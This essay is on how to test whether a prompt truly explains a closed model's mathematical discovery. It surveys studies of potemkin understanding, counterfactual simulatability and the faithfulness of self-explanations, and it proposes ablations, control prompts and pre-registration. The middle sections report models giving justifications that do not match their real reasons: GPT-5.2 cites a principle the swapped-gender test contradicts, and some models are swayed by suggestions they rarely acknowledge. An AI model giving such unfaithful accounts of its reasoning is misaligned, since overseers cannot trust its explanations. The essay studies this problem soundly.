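Teachers usually infer understanding from a few well-chosen questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make that mistake when defining a haiku and whenever they write one, so one question can reveal it.

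"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible use x as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*. A set of questions S is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S also agrees with it everywhere else, and S contains no unnecessary questions. If a model answers the keystone questions correctly but f(x) ≠ f*(x) for some other x, the paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were supposedly only façades.

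The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using each concept's definition as its keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. Even after a correct definition, they were wrong about 40 percent of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. They were wrong about 28 percent of the time when asked whether something was an example, where guessing would be wrong half the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write one, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme.

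These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably do much better on the same tasks. The assumption about people is also too generous, since many students can recite the definition of a limit without being able to use it. But the warning still applies to reproducing prompts. A fresh run's fluent restatement of the prompt's idea is weak evidence that it can use the idea, so the tester should also give it changed cases.

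Doing well on familiar cases isn't enough either. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) notes that weak Go programs have beaten superhuman ones by exploiting persistent blind spots. Guo concludes that superhuman performance in one range of situations is not enough evidence of understanding that transfers to others.

A person can understand how a model reached a result even if the model understands nothing. For example, we can explain how a pocket calculator multiplies without claiming that it understands multiplication. The model's ability to use an idea matters here mainly because it shows whether the idea contributed to the result.

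### Predicting behaviour or finding internal causes

People disagree about how much of a model's inner workings an explanation has to cover. On a purely behavioural view, it needn't cover any, and an explanation is complete if it lets us predict what the model will do in enough different situations.

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, defend a milder version of this view. They compare language models to an unfamiliar organism and argue that prompting is a way to study the models' behaviour. They distinguish prompt engineering, which adjusts a prompt until it works, from prompt science, which uses prompts to test claims that could turn out to be false. By this standard, SonOfLilit's rounds of editing were prompt engineering. Prompt science would have required SonOfLilit to make a prediction and test it, for example that the other copy would fail without the hint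 about cancelling determinants.

Holtzman and Tan also argue that the only completely faithful explanation of an output would be the entire computation behind it, which would be useless to a reader. This is a good reason not to demand every detail, but it doesn't show that behaviour is enough, and they don't claim that it is. They borrow three levels of explanation from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system does and why, what procedure it follows, and how its parts carry that procedure out. They think prompting is best for the first level and looking inside the model is best for the third, while both can help to identify the procedure. A reproducing prompt is a claim about procedure, so ideally it would be supported by evidence from both prompting and looking inside the model.

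A model's behaviour may not be enough to show how it reasons. Arithmetic on a clock face is an example. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Holtzman and Tan cite research which found that small neural networks can learn more than one method for this kind of addition, including one that turns the numbers into rotations around a circle. Two networks could use different methods and still give the same answer to every question, so someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell them apart.

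Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, found internal causes that a reader would probably not suspect. They had two open models judge ethical dilemmas, sometimes with a suggestion that the author of the story was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3 to 62.5 percent and a Gemma model's from 76.2 to 72.6 percent. They searched 500 responses from each model and found that DeepSeek acknowledged the suggestion 113 times and Gemma 4 times, though the search could have missed some.

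To trace the suggestion's influence, the researchers kept each response fixed and compared the probability of each next token with and without the suggestion in the prompt. They trained a small add-on to reproduce the difference by editing the model's internal activity. Many of the edits that mattered most were at the words of the question, or at spaces, line breaks and punctuation. They then tested the original models with activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run into another. Changing the activity at those places changed how the models framed the dilemma and sometimes the verdict.

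However, access to a model's internal activity doesn't guarantee a better explanation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model investigates another's unexpected behaviour by editing its prompts. In one case, Gemma was explaining a program that contained the function randomNum(max, min), and it gave the wrong range for the function's outputs in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the inputs a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently misled Gemma, because the function doesn't treat its inputs as a maximum and a minimum.

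Karvonen and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Claude did no better with any of three tools that read the model's internal activity than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. One tool's outputs explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6 percent of the cases where an edit changed the behaviour.

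These two studies are compatible. Im and colleagues changed the internal activity to see what happened, while Karvonen and colleagues allowed their tools only to read it, because changing it would come close to running the experiment that Claude was supposed to predict. Karvonen and colleagues' study also favoured behaviours that a clean edit to the prompt could explain. The results suggest that we learn more about causes by changing something than by inspecting it. With a closed model, outsiders can change only the prompt. This can be cheap: these investigations typically cost $1 or $2 each, though a difficult proof would cost far more.

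### Scoring explanations by their predictions

Counterfactual simulatability is a way of scoring an explanation by how well it helps someone predict a model's answers to new inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. A model answers a question x with y, and e is an explanation of that answer. The researchers change the question to x′ and record the model's new answer, y′. A predictor P, which may be a person or another model, then guesses y′ twice:

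first guess = P(x, y, x′),

second guess = P(x, y, e, x′).

If the second guess is right more often across many questions, the explanation helped. Mayne and colleagues' score is based on this comparison.

The predictor has to guess what the model will answer, even if that answer is wrong. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) instructs the predictor to predict the AI's behaviour and not to answer the question itself. Such instructions may not be enough. When Poché and colleagues explicitly told their predictors to simulate the other model, accuracy generally fell. They recommend including extra cases where the model is wrong, because a predictor can't get those right just by solving the problem.

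How much the new questions differ from the original also matters. Changes that are too small may miss how several factors combine, while changes that are too large may test something else. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that explained its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model will say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor needs the model's estimate of the bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't provide. In most of their own tests, Mayne and colleagues used pairs of real records that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure.

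The researchers also found explanations that sounded principled but gave the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. This single change showed that the stated principle could not be the whole reason.

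Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions to test how well people and language models could predict a model's behavior. Explanations helped both. For the weaker of two language-model predictors, seeing the original model's step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average, and seeing a justification written after the answer raised it by about 32. For the stronger one, both gains were about 15 points. Justifications written afterwards were therefore just as useful for prediction as step-by-step reasoning. A high score shows that an explanation is informative, but a good reconstruction could score as well as an accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

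A high score on one kind of change may also not carry over to others. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that made their answers easier to predict. Prediction accuracy rose by 35 points for changes involving planted clues, but by only 2 points on a more general set of changed questions. The improvement also didn't extend to clues against an answer, as opposed to clues for it.

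The evidence is mixed on whether models have special insight into their own behaviour. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. For each model, the other's predictions were as accurate as its own. Explaining an answer and predicting the effect of an edit are different tasks, so both findings may be right. Until the evidence is clearer, it would be unwise to trust a reproducing prompt just because the original model wrote it.

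The method would need changes to work for reproducing prompts, since every successful run on the original problem ends in the same theorem. One could show the prompt to some mathematicians but not to others, then ask both groups to predict which of a set of altered problems the model will solve in fresh runs, and where it will get stuck on the rest. If the mathematicians who had read the prompt predicted no better than the others, it would be hard to argue that the prompt had explained much to them.

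### A combined test

Most parts of a good test already exist in separate experiments, but nobody seems to have combined them all for a discovery made by a closed model. The table shows what each experiment could contribute.

| Part of the test | What it helps to rule out | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the prompt, predictions and scoring rules in advance | A lucky choice of prompt, or a standard that changes afterwards | None |
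| Repeated runs from a clean context | A single lucky success | The original model, by prompt |
| A control prompt of equal length | Gains from encouragement, general advice or extra text | The original model, by prompt |
| Removing each stated idea | Ideas that contribute nothing | The original model, and a larger budget |
| Altered problems | A memorised proof, or an idea that the run repeats but doesn't use | The original model, and an expert to choose the changes |
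| Runs on other models | A prompt that relies on one model's habits | Several other models |
| Comparison with a trace that a third party already holds | A workable route that the original run didn't take | The company's cooperation |

With a public model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, outsiders could do everything except compare against the trace. If the model is unreleased, they could do little beyond the runs on other models.

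Before the first scored run, the tester should publish the prompt, a numbered list of its ideas, the planned number of runs, and the rules for deciding whether a run succeeded and which route it took. Earlier trial runs don't count. If the prompt has to stay secret for a while, the tester can instead publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text.

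The control prompt should have the same length, tone and instructions, but replace the important ideas with other true statements from the same field. This guards against some forms of leakage, but a person still has to check the prompt for others. A control that uses a different line of reasoning, such as proving the theorem about odd numbers by induction instead of nested squares, is also worth trying because it may work just as well.

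To find out which ideas matter, the tester replaces them one at a time with neutral text. Small samples make the results hard to interpret. Suppose the full prompt works in 10 of 20 runs. If it works in only 2 of 20 without a certain idea, chance is an unlikely explanation, since a difference at least that large would occur about 1.4 percent of the time if the idea had no effect. If it works in 5 of 20, that probability is about 19 percent, so the tester couldn't conclude much even though the success rate halved.

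Removing one idea at a time can also miss ideas that substitute for each other. If a prompt mentions both nested squares and induction, the model can succeed when either one is removed, but perhaps not when both are. Testing six ideas singly and in pairs requires 21 shortened prompts. At 20 runs each, that is 420 runs, or $126,000 if every run costs the $300 that Adamczewski and Bloom allowed per problem. A tester with less money would have to choose in advance the pairs most likely to be substitutes.

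The tester should include some altered problems where the idea ought to work and others where it ought to fail. Renaming the objects in the problem is a useful first step, but some changes also need to affect the mathematics. In the cycle double cover problem, for example, the tester could allow the graph to have a bridge. A model could reject the new claim immediately, without understanding the original argument, because a bridge can't belong to any loop. So the tester should show it that argument and ask for the first step that fails when a bridge is allowed.

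If the graph has a bridge, the old proof fails at the step that gives each edge a three-bit label other than 000. The labels at every point have to add up to 000. Adding those sums over all the points on one side of the bridge counts every other edge on that side twice, so those edges cancel out. The bridge's own label would then have to be 000, which the rules forbid. A run that finds this has shown it can work out what the labels are for. A run that labels the bridge anyway and continues with the old proof is probably just repeating the idea.

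Holtzman and Tan see running a prompt on other models as a way to separate fundamental abilities from the quirks of one model. But the prompt may fail on those models because they are too weak, so this part of the test should count for less than the other parts.

For the final comparison, the company should give the full trace to a third party before anyone writes the prompt. The third party can then show an expert reader the trace and, say, four descriptions of how the model might have reached the result, without revealing which one comes from the prompt. A reader who guessed would pick the right description a quarter of the time. A match is much weaker evidence if the prompt's author has already read the trace, because the prompt would then be expected to match it. Even if the author hasn't seen the trace, a match is limited evidence because the trace can leave out some of what caused the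 result.

### How much the results should change our minds

Some simple arithmetic shows why these tests are worth combining. The figures are invented for illustration. Let H be the claim that the prompt captures the route the original run took. Bayes' rule tells us how to update our belief after a result:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if H is true) / (chance of the result if H is false).

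Suppose that H has a 50 percent chance of being true, and that fresh runs would reproduce the result with a probability of 0.9 if the prompt captures the route and 0.6 if it doesn't. The second figure is high because many prompts that describe a different route would also work. A success would multiply the even starting odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability of H to only 60 percent. A failure would be stronger evidence, because it would multiply the odds by 0.1/0.4 and lower the probability to 20 percent.

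Now suppose the tester removes the prompt's main idea and the success rate falls sharply. If the chance of such a drop is 0.7 when H is true and 0.1 when H is false, and the two tests are independent, the drop multiplies the odds of H by 7. The odds rise from 1.5 to 10.5, a probability of about 91 percent.

Most of this increase depends on the figure of 0.1, which could easily be too low. The figure is reasonable if the model can often solve the problem by another route, because removing an idea that the original run never used should then barely lower the success rate. But if the model almost never succeeds without hints, removing any workable hint will lower the success rate, whether or not the original run used it. If the figure were 0.5, the final probability would be only about 68 percent. For the hardest discoveries, removing ideas from the prompt may therefore reveal much more about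 what fresh runs need than about what the original run did.

Once we know that a prompt works reliably, we learn almost nothing new about the route from more successes, so it would also be a mistake to multiply the odds by 1.5 for every successful run. Ten successes would then give odds of almost 58 to 1, or a probability of 98 percent.

Different tests can also be wrong for the same reason. Suppose Lean can't check the task, so the tester uses a language model to grade the answers. If the grader tends to accept flawed arguments that mention the expected idea, runs with the full prompt will appear to succeed. When the tester removes the idea from the prompt, the runs will stop mentioning it and appear to fail. Both results will look like evidence for the prompt even though they come from the same grading error.

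Suppose that half of the cases where H is false but the prompt still seemed to work involve a shared error of this kind, and that the error gives the test of removing the idea a 70 percent chance of supporting the prompt. In the other half, the chance is still 10 percent. The average is 40 percent, so a supportive result multiplies the odds of H by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, instead of 7. The final probability of H is then about 72 percent instead of 91.

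Using several models as graders may not solve the problem. Idrissi often asks two or three other models to look for mistakes in an argument, but he doesn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation, because models' errors are correlated. In Poché and colleagues' experiments, three predictors from different companies gave the same answer about 85 percent of the time. Some of that agreement came from correct answers, but it still leaves fewer chances for one model to correct another.

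Tests are more useful together when they can go wrong for different reasons. A proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on whether an argument mentions the expected idea, and a mathematician who predicts the results beforehand can't adjust the predictions to fit them. A trace deposited before the tests is especially valuable because it comes from the original run, so errors in the fresh runs can't affect it.
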